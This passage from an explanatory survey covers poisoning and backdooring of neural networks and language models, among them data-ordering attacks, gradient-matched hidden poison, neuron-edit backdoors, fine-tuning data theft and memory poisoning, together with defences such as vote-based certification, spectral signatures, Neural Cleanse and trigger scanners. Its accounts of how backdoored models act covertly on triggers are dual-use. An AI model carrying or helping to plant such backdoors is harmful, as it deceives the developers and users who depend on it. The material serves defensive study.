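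Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that a backdoored model does not work by running malicious code, so a scan for such code would probably find nothing. The publisher does not have to poison any data either. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent into a backdoored one by editing fewer than ten neurons. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining. Microsoft's researchers also found that frontier AI agents could identify the unusual edits.

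Two days after publishing that work, Microsoft issued a broader warning about coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and models can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker runs code on somebody else's machine. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds software packages and prompt templates to the list of things agent developers take from outsiders. Tampering with these packages or templates can compromise an agent without changing what the model has learned.

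A backdoored model can also let its publisher steal a customer's training data. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat queries from their training data when given a secret instruction. After a customer fine-tuned such a model on 5,000 private examples, the publisher could recover up to 76.3 per cent of the queries word for word just by using the finished model. If the publisher already knew the opening words, the figure rose to 94.9 per cent. The attack relies on fine-tuning that trains the model to predict the queries as well as the answers, which is the default in several open-source training programs.

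### Who has tried it?

Strong evidence of a real attack would show that someone planted data, that a developer trained on it and that the model changed as a result. The evidence about actual campaigns mostly covers only the planting of data.

The clearest attempts to poison training data are public protests. In January 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a tool that lets artists alter their pictures so that image generators trained on them learn the wrong thing. It uses a form of clean-label poisoning that can make a picture of a dog look like a cat to the model. In the developers' own tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produced for a given prompt. Those tests show that the method can work, and artists' use of the tool shows that people want to poison training data, but neither shows that a company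 has trained on enough altered pictures to damage a commercial model.

Campaigns against AI crawlers provide weaker evidence. Nepenthes, a program that appeared in January 2025, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, which it can fill with nonsense. Poison Fountain, a campaign from early 2026, asks website owners to feed corrupted material to crawlers. Site owners can tell from their logs that a crawler downloaded the material, but not what happened to it afterwards. Graf and colleagues' results suggest that much of it would be lost, since most of the pages they tested failed the filters and rewriting destroyed nearly all the random text.

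To find covert attacks, Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. They found one suspicious domain in Conceptual Captions, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, although they inspected only a sample of the domains with altered pictures. The search covered downloads up to August 2022 and a single method of attack, so it provides little evidence about what people have tried since.

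### Poisoned training data and poisoned search results

Propaganda aimed at chatbots is the hardest case to judge, because many chatbots search the web before answering. A chatbot that repeats a false claim may have learned it in training or just retrieved it from a web page. Press reports often call both cases "poisoning".

The best-known example is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that when ten leading chatbots were asked about the network's false claims, they repeated them in about a third of their answers. Some answers linked directly to the network's articles. These findings are good evidence that propaganda reached users through search, but they don't show that any model had learned the claims in training. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year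 and found that only 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to the network's sites. They concluded that chatbots mostly cited these sites when reliable sources had written little about the subject.

The fix depends on whether the chatbot found the false claim through search or learned it in training. If it came from search, the search provider can remove the page from its results, and the chatbot will stop reading it. If the model learned the claim in training, removing the page changes nothing until the developer retrains or replaces the model. A tester can get a rough idea of the source by asking the same question with search turned off. If the false claim disappears, it probably came from search. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training, though possibly from ordinary people repeating it rather than from a deliberate campaign.

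Attackers may also target assistants that remember earlier conversations. They can plant false facts or unauthorised instructions in an assistant's stored memory, which can influence later answers. Microsoft calls this "AI memory poisoning". It doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting the planted memories is enough to stop it.

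## Can the order of the training data do harm by itself?

Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can damage a network using only genuine, correctly labelled examples, by controlling the order in which the network receives them. The attackers described so far all had to get something into the training data, such as a wrong label, an altered picture or a planted comment. In the 2021 experiments, the damage ranged from none to a network that did no better than guessing, depending mostly on whether the attacker could only rearrange whole batches or could also choose which examples went into each one.

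### Why order matters

Each SGD update moves the parameters, so the next batch's gradient comes from a slightly different place. Suppose a network at $\theta$ trains on batch $A$ and then on batch $B$. By the time it reaches $B$, the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla \hat L_B(\theta) - \eta\, H_B(\theta)\,\nabla \hat L_A(\theta).$$

Here $H_B$ is the Hessian of the loss on $B$, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Only the second part depends on $A$, and it would be absent if $A$ had not come first.

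Let $g_j$ and $H_j$ be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on batch $j$, both taken at the starting point $\theta_1$. Adding up these corrections over an epoch of $N$ batches gives the expansion that Shumailov and colleagues used:

$$\theta_{N+1} - \theta_1 = -\eta\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_N) + \eta^2 \sum_{k<j} H_j\, g_k + O(N^3\eta^3).$$

The first sum is the same in any order. The second sum pairs each batch $j$ with every batch $k$ that came before it, so it changes when the order changes. So, to second order, the order of the batches affects only the term with the squared learning rate.

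An example with one parameter shows the effect. Let the loss on batch $A$ be $(\theta-1)^2/2$ and the loss on batch $B$ be $(\theta+1)^2/2$. Training on $A$ pulls the parameter towards 1, and training on $B$ pulls it towards $-1$. The combined loss is lowest at 0, and training starts there with a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$. If $A$ comes first, its gradient is $-1$ and the parameter moves to 0.1. The gradient of $B$ is then 1.1, so the second update moves the parameter to $-0.01$. If $B$ comes first, the parameter ends at $+0.01$. In both cases, the parameter ends $\eta^2$ away from 0, in the direction of the last batch.

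A difference of 0.01 is tiny, but it grows if similar batches arrive together. With 20 copies of each batch, the parameter ends at about $-0.05$ if the batches alternate, starting with $A$, and typically within 0.2 of zero if they come in random order. If all 20 copies of $A$ come before the 20 copies of $B$, it ends at $-0.77$, although the data are the same.

The expansion explains the mechanism but can't predict how much damage an attack will do, which has to be measured by experiment. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so an epoch in batches of 32 takes 1,563 updates. At a learning rate of 0.1, $N\eta$ is over 150, so the remaining terms may not be small.

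### Rearranging batches and examples

Shumailov and colleagues tried three kinds of interference. Batch reordering changes the order of the batches but not their contents. In batch reshuffling, the attacker moves individual examples between batches, and can fill one batch with examples on which the network's loss is low. Under both, the network still trains on every example once per epoch. Under batch replacement, some examples can appear repeatedly and others not at all.

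The black-box attacker starts without access to the network or knowledge of the data. During the first epoch, the attacker passes on the random batches unchanged, keeps a copy of the data and trains a surrogate model on it. From then on, the attacker ranks the examples or batches by the surrogate's loss and delivers them in a pattern based on the ranking. One pattern runs from low loss to high, another runs from high to low, and two others alternate between the two sides of the ranking. An attacker could try to maximise the order-dependent term directly, but this would take far more computation. Ranking by loss works as a substitute because examples with a large loss usually also have a large gradient.

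The surrogate can be much weaker than the network under attack. For CIFAR-10, the researchers attacked a ResNet-18 using LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, as the surrogate, and found that black-box reshuffling worked as well as a white-box version. They also tested CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, and AGNews, a collection of news articles sorted by subject. The table gives each network's test accuracy at its best point in training, with the range over the four patterns.

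| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Whole batches reordered | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Examples reshuffled between batches | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

The figures for reshuffling understate the damage to the image classifiers. They were most accurate at the end of the first epoch, before the attacker had started to interfere. In almost all later epochs their accuracy was close to chance, which is 10 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 1 per cent for CIFAR-100.

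Reordering whole batches did less harm, and its effect on the news classifier was negligible. It is weaker partly because a randomly drawn batch already contains a mixture of examples, so its gradient is fairly close to the average and the attacker has less to exploit. With reshuffling, the attacker can create batches whose gradients point in very different directions, like the long runs of $A$ and $B$ above.

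On CIFAR-10, the networks trained on reordered data also reached over 99 per cent accuracy on their training pictures, compared with 95.5 per cent for the normal network, but they did worse on new pictures. A developer who watched only the training accuracy would have thought that training was going well.

Even a brief attack can do harm. In another experiment on CIFAR-10, Shumailov and colleagues attacked only the tenth epoch and left the order random before and after it. Batches that each contained a single class did the most harm, undoing much of what the network had learned. Reordering whole batches from low to high loss did less harm, but the network was still about 3 percentage points worse after 90 more epochs of normal training.

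### Backdoors made from genuine pictures

Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors, a subtler attack than ruining a network. They used batches of genuine pictures whose gradient resembles that of a poisoned batch. Geiping and colleagues had matched gradients by altering pictures slightly, whereas here the attacker only chooses among pictures already in the dataset.

The attacker first makes a private batch $\hat X$ of pictures that carry the trigger and the false label, and computes the gradient it would produce. The network never trains on this batch. Instead, the attacker looks for genuine examples $X_i$ that minimise

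$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \hat L(\hat X;\theta_k) - \nabla_\theta \hat L(X_i;\theta_k)\big\|^2.$$

An SGD update on the chosen examples then moves the parameters in roughly the same direction as the poisoned batch would have. There are too many possible batches to search for the best one, so the researchers drew 300 random candidates and took the one whose update was closest to the poisoned batch's. They also filled up to 30 per cent of each batch with ordinary examples to preserve the network's normal accuracy. Most networks acquired the backdoor after three to five of these batches.

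They trained a VGG16 network normally on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs, then tested two triggers on it. One was a flag-like pattern over the whole picture, and the other was nine white lines across the top. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Trigger and access | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, white-box | 91.0% | 77.1% | 69.5% |
| Flag, black-box | 56.3% | 48.8% | 68.1% |
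| White lines, white-box | 33.9% | 25.0% | 21.8% |
| White lines, black-box | 17.6% | 16.6% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary training, no attack | 10.9% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Poisoning with altered pictures | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The best results, 91 per cent white-box and 68 per cent black-box, were far above the 10 per cent expected by chance, but they varied a lot with the class the attacker wanted, with standard deviations of 13 and 19 points. The white lines barely worked for a black-box attacker. The flag also caused some errors other than the one the attacker wanted. In the black-box attack with batches of 64, the network misclassified 78 per cent of pictures with the flag but gave only 49 per cent of them the attacker's label.

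The backdoored networks classified normal pictures about as well as the unattacked ones, with test accuracies between 78 and 83 per cent. Testing them on normal pictures would therefore not have revealed the attack.

The toy classifier with the sticker helps explain why the choice of trigger matters so much. Its clean examples had no gradient for the sticker's weight, so no selection of them could have planted the backdoor. Shumailov and colleagues' method similarly requires, mathematically, that the gradients of the genuine examples vary in every direction. Deep networks come closer to meeting this requirement because the filters that respond to a flag also respond to ordinary pictures. A trigger that activates parts of the network that ordinary pictures rarely use should be harder to plant this way, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

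### Order and fairness

An attacker may also want a network that is accurate overall but treats one group of people worse. In a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge's computer security researchers, the group behind the ordering attack imagined a company that wants a secretly sexist credit-scoring system. The company collects representative data but starts training with ten rich men and ten poor women, relying on those early examples to bias the result.

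Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, found that order can have this kind of effect, but that the order at the end of training is what matters. They trained small networks to predict from US census data whether a person had a high income. To measure fairness, they averaged two gaps between men and women, one in how often the network correctly predicted a high income and the other in how often it wrongly did so.

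This fairness measure varied widely between training runs, and data order caused nearly all of the variation. When 50 networks had different starting weights but received the data in the same order, their fairness rose and fell together from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94. When the networks had the same starting weights but different orders, the correlation was 0.04. The networks changed their predictions most often for women with high incomes, the smallest group in the data.

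Ganesh and colleagues then trained fully trained networks for one more epoch, using an order the researchers had designed. The dataset stayed the same, but they arranged the later batches to contain a fixed ratio of high-income to low-income women and moved the leftover examples to the beginning. With a ratio of one to one, the networks became about as fair as those trained with standard methods for reducing bias. With a ratio of one to three, they became less fair than before, while their overall performance changed little. The harmful order also made networks trained with two of those methods less fair.

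These results cast doubt on the blog's version of the credit-scoring story. If the last few hundred batches largely determine how a network treats each group, twenty unrepresentative people at the start of training should have little effect on the result. A dishonest company would do better to put them at the end. An attacker who controls only one epoch in the middle would also be limited, because a later epoch in random order would probably undo the bias.

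### Follow-up experiments and larger models

No independent group seems to have published a direct replication of Shumailov and colleagues' experiments. In the closest follow-up, *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), Li, Qiu and colleagues chose the order differently. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative, and a unit that outputs zero for every example receives no gradient and may never recover. Their white-box attack places a short sequence of genuine examples at the start of training to push units into this state. At each position, they tried the available candidates and kept the one that most reduced the sum of the weights in a chosen layer.

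Placing 100 of the 60,000 MNIST training digits first reduced test accuracy after five epochs from 95.93 to 95.04 per cent, an effect Li and colleagues describe as modest. Each figure comes from a single run, and a sequence of 50 examples did less harm than one of 20, so chance may account for part of the difference.

LeDoux (2026), an independent researcher, found a much stronger effect in *The Order Is The Message*. LeDoux trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 9,973. The training set contained only 0.3 per cent of all possible pairs. Reshuffling the examples in every epoch gave 0.30 per cent test accuracy after 5,000 epochs. Repeating one fixed order in every epoch gave 99.5 per cent, in one case within 487 epochs. Sorting the examples by their answers prevented learning altogether.

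One of the successful orders was a random shuffle that LeDoux never changed. A fixed order lets the small corrections from each pair of neighbouring batches accumulate over many epochs, whereas reshuffling would make them cancel. But the task was an extreme case. With a smaller number in place of 9,973 and about a quarter of all pairs in the training set, networks learned the task with or without a fixed order, and learned only about 20 per cent faster with one. Order may therefore matter most when the examples alone barely contain enough information.

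Nobody appears to have published an order-only attack on a large language model. Shumailov and colleagues attacked text classifiers and report that their backdoor method also works on language tasks, but those models were tiny by current standards. The nearest evidence at a larger scale comes from Souly and colleagues, who used false data and found that the position of the poisoned examples in fine-tuning affected whether a backdoor survived.

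Pretraining would also pose practical problems for this attacker. The black-box method collects the data during one epoch and attacks in later ones, but developers often train on most of their text only once. The attacker would instead have to read data before the model trains on it, and run a surrogate fast enough to rank text for a very large training run. Fine-tuning looks like an easier target because the datasets are small and the model trains on them last.

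### Why not simply change the data?

In a blog post, *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman objected that someone with enough access to reorder the data should be able to change the data too. Altered pictures plant a backdoor almost every time, so an attacker would seem to have no reason to use reordering, which is less reliable.

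Shumailov and colleagues argue mainly that ordering attacks are harder to detect. Anyone who compares the dataset with the original can find an altered example, but an ordering attack leaves every file unchanged, so the cryptographic hashes that protect web-scale datasets against replaced pictures would all match. They also point out that large training systems have many parts, including storage managers and programs that fetch data in advance, and that different parties may control them. Anderson (2021), a co-author, similarly said in a talk that the datasets themselves often belong to other departments or other firms.

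This answer is only partly convincing. Malicious code in a data loader could alter pictures in memory without changing the stored dataset, so a later comparison of the files would also find nothing. The ordering attack is safer for the attacker only if someone checks the examples as they enter the network, or if the attacker can influence the order but can't change the content.

One commenter on Gelman's post gave the example of an outside contributor to the training software who sets the random seed to a particular value, supposedly to make results reproducible. The seed is the number from which a program generates its "random" order, so this one harmless-looking line of code determines the whole sequence. Choosing the seed gives the attacker much less control than Shumailov and colleagues assumed, because every seed produces a thoroughly mixed order, and no realistic search would find one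 with long runs of a single class. It could work better for making a model less fair, because Ganesh and colleagues found large differences in fairness between ordinary random orders.

How easily an attack is noticed also depends on what the developer monitors. Another commenter suggested watching how accuracy and simple statistics, such as the average brightness of the pictures, vary from batch to batch. Counting the labels in each batch would immediately expose single-class batches, and a developer would notice a network with 10 per cent accuracy without any special checks. The backdoor is more serious because it needs only a few unusual batches and hardly affects accuracy on ordinary inputs.

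### Proving which order the training used

Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. Testing whether the numbers look random is not enough. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, hid an attack in a random number generator, and NIST's suggested tests failed to detect it. The attack targeted randomised smoothing, a certified defence that adds random noise to inputs, and made its guarantees wrong by a factor of up to 81. It did not target data order, but the tests have the same weakness there.

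A stronger approach prevents an attacker from choosing the order and lets others check it. The developer commits to a seed, a public algorithm turns it into the order of the batches, and anyone with the seed can recompute the correct order. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) takes the seed from the latest block of a blockchain, so nobody can prepare for it. *zkUnlearner* (2025), which presents a method for proving that a model has forgotten certain data, shows that with publicly verifiable randomness, a trainer who wants to pass off one batch as another can choose only among the batches that the seed produced. For CIFAR-10 in batches of 32, that means 1,563 candidates per epoch instead of every possible combination of 32 pictures.

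A committed seed fixes the order that training should use, but malicious code can ignore it, so someone still has to check what reached the network. Proof-of-learning schemes do this by saving copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. A verifier then repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and compares the results. Small rounding differences between graphics processors make exact agreement difficult, so *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) also records rounding decisions so that an auditor can reproduce the run and compare checkpoint hashes.

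In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) added a check that needs less computation. They derive the seed from the dataset and use it to fix both the starting weights and the data order. They then use the fact that a language model fits text unusually well just after training on it. In tests on GPT-2 and the Pythia models, this effect peaked at the checkpoint right after each stretch of data, so a verifier can see whether the claimed sequence matches the real one. The checks can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the computation of the training run.

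This test would probably miss a rearrangement within a single stretch between checkpoints, because the model would still have trained on the same text by the end of it. The verifier has to repeat the training to catch that. Choi and colleagues also say their methods are not provably robust, and other researchers had already broken earlier proof-of-learning schemes. Most of this work assumes a dishonest trainer trying to deceive an outsider. In an ordering attack the trainer may be the victim, but a developer could use the same tools to check a cloud provider or their own data loader.

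In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025), Jia, Wyllie and colleagues designed a check for this kind of customer. It sends randomly chosen parts of the training to several cloud providers and compares the weights they return. In a test where half the providers planted backdoors, it identified 99.6 per cent of those providers. The method assumes that the providers don't cooperate. Jia and colleagues mention order-only backdoors in a footnote, but the attacks they tested used altered data or changed the training procedure. They treat differences in data order as one harmless reason why honest providers return different weights, so their method might be less able to detect an order-only attack.

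Cryptographic proofs could in principle verify every update without repeating any of them, but Jia and colleagues considered in 2025 that they required too much computation for practical use. Researchers are still looking for checks that need less computation; *OVIG* (2026), for example, uses signals from the gradients. A developer who mainly fears a faulty or malicious data loader can start with a simpler check, which is to record the identity of each example as it enters the network and compare that record with the order the seed should have produced. The recording has to happen outside the data loader, because malicious code in the loader could falsify it.

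## What protects against poisoned training data?

A record of the delivery order lets a developer confirm that a network trained on the intended examples, but not that those examples were harmless. A developer can try to keep poisoned examples out of the dataset, train in a way that limits their influence, or examine the finished model for a backdoor. Each defence relies on an assumption about the attack, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

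### Before training: provenance and filtering

Provenance is the record of where data came from and who could have changed it. Cryptographic hashes protect a dataset against pictures swapped after its release, but not against poison already present when the maintainers computed the hashes. A developer can also favour trusted sources. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggests giving anonymous web text less weight, because the backdoors in its experiments survived all the clean training that followed. Trusted sources can also contain poison, as the timed Wikipedia edits show.

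Developers can also filter training data by its content. For labelled pictures, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu proposed in 2018 relabelling any example whose nearest neighbours mostly have a different label. This catches crude label flipping, but it assumes that poisoned examples are mislabelled, so it is poorly suited to clean-label poisoning. For text, developers mostly rely on the quality filters they already use.

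A text filter has to catch nearly all poisoned documents because an attacker needs only a small number to get through. Suppose 250 are enough for a backdoor. The attacker can get that many past a filter that catches 90 per cent of poisoned documents by writing 2,500, or past one that catches 99 per cent by writing 25,000. An attacker who could supply 0.1 per cent of the largest dataset in Souly and colleagues' experiments could submit 155,000 poisoned documents, and the filter would have to catch more than 99.8 per cent of them to let through fewer than 250.

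False alarms are also a problem. In a dataset of that size (about 155 million documents), a filter that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the clean documents would flag about 1.5 million. Developers already throw away most of what they crawl, so losing this text would probably do little harm. But nobody could read 1.5 million documents to find out whether an attack was under way.

Filters also depend on poisoned text having a recognizable feature. The declarations in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* had no conversation format for a filter to match, and those with the ordinary trigger contained no rare string either.

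### Poison that does not contain the planted behaviour

Searching the corpus for the harmful output itself, such as a suspicious command, can miss poisoned data. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier et al., 2025) showed that a language model can learn a response that appears nowhere in its training text.

Bouaziz and colleagues adapted the gradient matching that Geiping and colleagues had used on images. The attacker picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and looks for a different text whose gradient on a surrogate model matches that of the secret pair. Tokens, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts, so there is no gradient to follow from one text to the next. Bouaziz and colleagues instead optimised a set of probabilities for the token at each position and then drew the poison from those probabilities.

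They trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005 per cent were poison. For the largest model, that is at most 500,000 tokens, similar to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. They then gave the model each secret prompt and checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among its 20 most likely predictions. A random token has a 0.04 per cent chance of being among them. The probability that an unpoisoned model would match the largest model's result by chance is about $10^{-55}$. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

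The researchers wanted the owner of a text collection to be able to plant a secret in it and later test whether a company had trained on the collection. That use is harmless, but an attacker could use the same method to hide a harmful behaviour from anyone who searches for it by name.

*Winter Soldier* defeats a search for particular strings but not yet an ordinary quality filter. Its poison read as a jumble of words, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every piece of it as low quality. The method also assumes that the attacker knows how the developer's model splits text into tokens. The attacker's surrogate model did not have to be the same size as the developer's model, and poison made with a larger surrogate worked better on the smallest model.

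### During training: many models and a vote

A developer who can't identify the poison can still limit how much of the system it reaches. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turned this idea into a certified defence. It uses a hash of each training example to assign the example to one of $k$ parts, trains a separate network on each part, and has the networks vote on every new picture. Because the hash depends only on the example, adding one poisoned example changes only one part and therefore at most one vote.

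Suppose 1,100 networks look at a picture, and 900 vote "stop" while 200 vote "speed limit". In the worst case, a poisoned example turns one "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the number of added or removed examples that certainly cannot change the result is

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

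where $t$ is 0 if the winner would also win a tie and 1 if the runner-up would. Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of the class that comes first in a fixed list. With 900 votes against 200, 350 poisoned examples could bring the count to 550 each. If "stop" wins ties, the guarantee covers all 350, and otherwise it covers 349. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, perhaps in a different part. The guarantee therefore covers only about 175 altered pictures.

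The developer can use this result even if the dataset is already poisoned. If the votes come from data that contains 300 poisoned additions, the same calculation shows that the data without them would have given the same answer. Levine and Feizi also sort each part and fix the random seeds before training, so rearranging the stored dataset has no effect.

This defence reduces accuracy because each network trains on only a small part of the data. The table shows results for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of additions or removals that the guarantee covers for at least half of the test pictures.

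| Dataset | Networks | Average accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

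The guarantee cannot exceed half the number of networks, so a larger guarantee requires more networks, each trained on less data. This works on MNIST, because a network can learn digits from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10 the networks become so inaccurate that the vote is close and the guarantee shrinks. Even the largest guarantee on CIFAR-10 is far too small to cover Geiping and colleagues' attack, which altered 500 pictures and therefore counts as 1,000 changes.

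A much stronger defence is possible if the attacker can change only labels. Each network can then learn from all the pictures without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 networks, this version reached 89.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 flipped labels for half of the test pictures. Clean-label poisoning breaks this defence's assumption because it alters the pictures.

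The method is impractical for large language models. A guarantee against 250 added documents requires at least 500 models, even if they all agree. Splitting Souly and colleagues' 260 billion tokens among 500 models would give each one 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, rather than 13 billion. Training 500 full-sized models on separate data would take 500 times as much text and computation. Voting is also awkward, because good models word the same answer differently. They would have to vote on one token at a time, and all 500 would have to run for each one.

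The guarantee is also very conservative because it is based on the assumption that a single poisoned example can take over a whole model. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor in any model. Splitting the data probably protects better than the certificate guarantees, but nobody can prove how much better without further assumptions about the attack.

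### After training: three older methods for image classifiers

Defences that act after training look for traces of a backdoor. Li and colleagues note that these defences usually need access to the model's internals and a small set of clean examples. Much of the later work builds on three methods from 2018 and 2019.

Spectral signatures, which Brandon Tran and others introduced in 2018, use the trained network to find poison in its own training set. For every training picture in a class, the defender records the network's internal representation $r_i$. The defender then finds the direction $v$ along which these representations vary most, and gives each picture the score

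$$\big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $\bar r$ is the class average. Stop signs with stickers that carry the label "speed limit" should form a small cluster away from the genuine speed-limit signs, and so get high scores. The defender removes the highest-scoring pictures and trains again. This requires the training set, which someone who downloads a finished model rarely has. It also assumes that the network represents poisoned pictures differently from clean ones. A data-ordering attack leaves no altered pictures to remove.

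Neural Cleanse, published by Bolun Wang and others in 2019, works without the training set and tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class $y$, it looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which determines where the pattern covers the picture, that minimise

$$\sum_x L\big((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta,\; y\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1.$$

The first term makes pictures of every kind be classified as $y$, and the second keeps the mask small. Making any sign look like a speed limit takes a large change in a clean network but only a patch the size of the sticker in a network with a backdoor, so an unusually small mask for one class suggests a backdoor. The method assumes a small trigger in a fixed place, and an attacker can violate that assumption by spreading a faint pattern over the whole picture.

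Fine-pruning, which Kang Liu and others proposed in 2018, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures and then briefly retrains the network on clean data. Pruning can remove a backdoor because backdoors often use neurons that are otherwise inactive, like those that Gu and colleagues found responding only to their stickers. An attacker who anticipates the pruning can build the backdoor into neurons that clean pictures also use. The retraining is meant to deal with that case, but training on clean data removes only some backdoors.

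In language models, it may also be harder to know what to remove. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers split the models' internal activity into separate features and used these to identify prompts with the trigger almost perfectly. The features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, but suppressing certain later features stopped the language switch.

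### Reconstructing triggers in language models

Neural Cleanse is hard to apply to language models. It runs one search per class, but a language model can produce any text. Triggers are also harder to search for, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ possible five-token triggers.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid most of this search by getting the model to reveal its own poison. This is the scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. It relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, and that the backdoored models in their tests reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

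1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The output often contains fragments of the poisoned examples.
2. It looks for strings that recur in this output, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It places each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the effect. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the model's normal answer. The rest of the prompt also pays little attention to it, in the technical sense that the model's attention weights between the two are low.
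4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoors (88 per cent) that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Two earlier methods did worse on the same kind of backdoor. For Llama-3.1-8B, the detection rate was 83 per cent for the scanner, 77 per cent for BAIT, which reconstructs the attacker's output, and 42 per cent for ICLScan, which needs to be told what behaviour to look for.

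Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13. Anyone who scans a public repository needs a far lower rate. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the clean ones, the scanner would raise about 11 false alarms for every backdoor it found.

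A scanner doesn't have to recover a backdoor's exact trigger, because other inputs can also activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger was often enough, and that in the smallest model a single token from it worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could also activate backdoors.

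An attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to ignore near misses, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test the scanner against such an attack. The scanner is designed mainly for fixed triggers, and it needs the model's weights. The researchers say it requires no knowledge of the attacker's aim, but its last step involves a guess about that aim. One version measures how similar the answers become, and the other counts security flaws in code. A backdoor that did something else might need a new test. Microsoft reports that the scanner can also miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models.

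Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, object that the scanner depends on memorised poison. They trained a model whose backdoor responded to a topic and tone rather than a fixed string, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples.

Their own method starts with a public model that the defender trusts, and trains it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If $h_\ell$ is a model's activity at layer $\ell$, the defender then scores new prompts by the remaining difference:

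$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \big\| h_\ell^{\text{trusted}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\|.$$

The trusted copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because the ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger. Prompts with the trigger should therefore score high. Prompts on related subjects should too, which gives the defender a clue.

In one test, obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter triggered the backdoor. The method's ranking scored 0.74 on a measure of how close the relevant prompts came to the top, calculated over the first ten places. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random order scored 0.01. For a backdoor triggered by a fixed string, the method scored only 0.34. The test set was somewhat favourable because the researchers had asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, though they expected any large collection to contain such prompts. The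 method only ranks prompts for a person to read, so it has no detection or false-alarm rate to compare with the scanner's.

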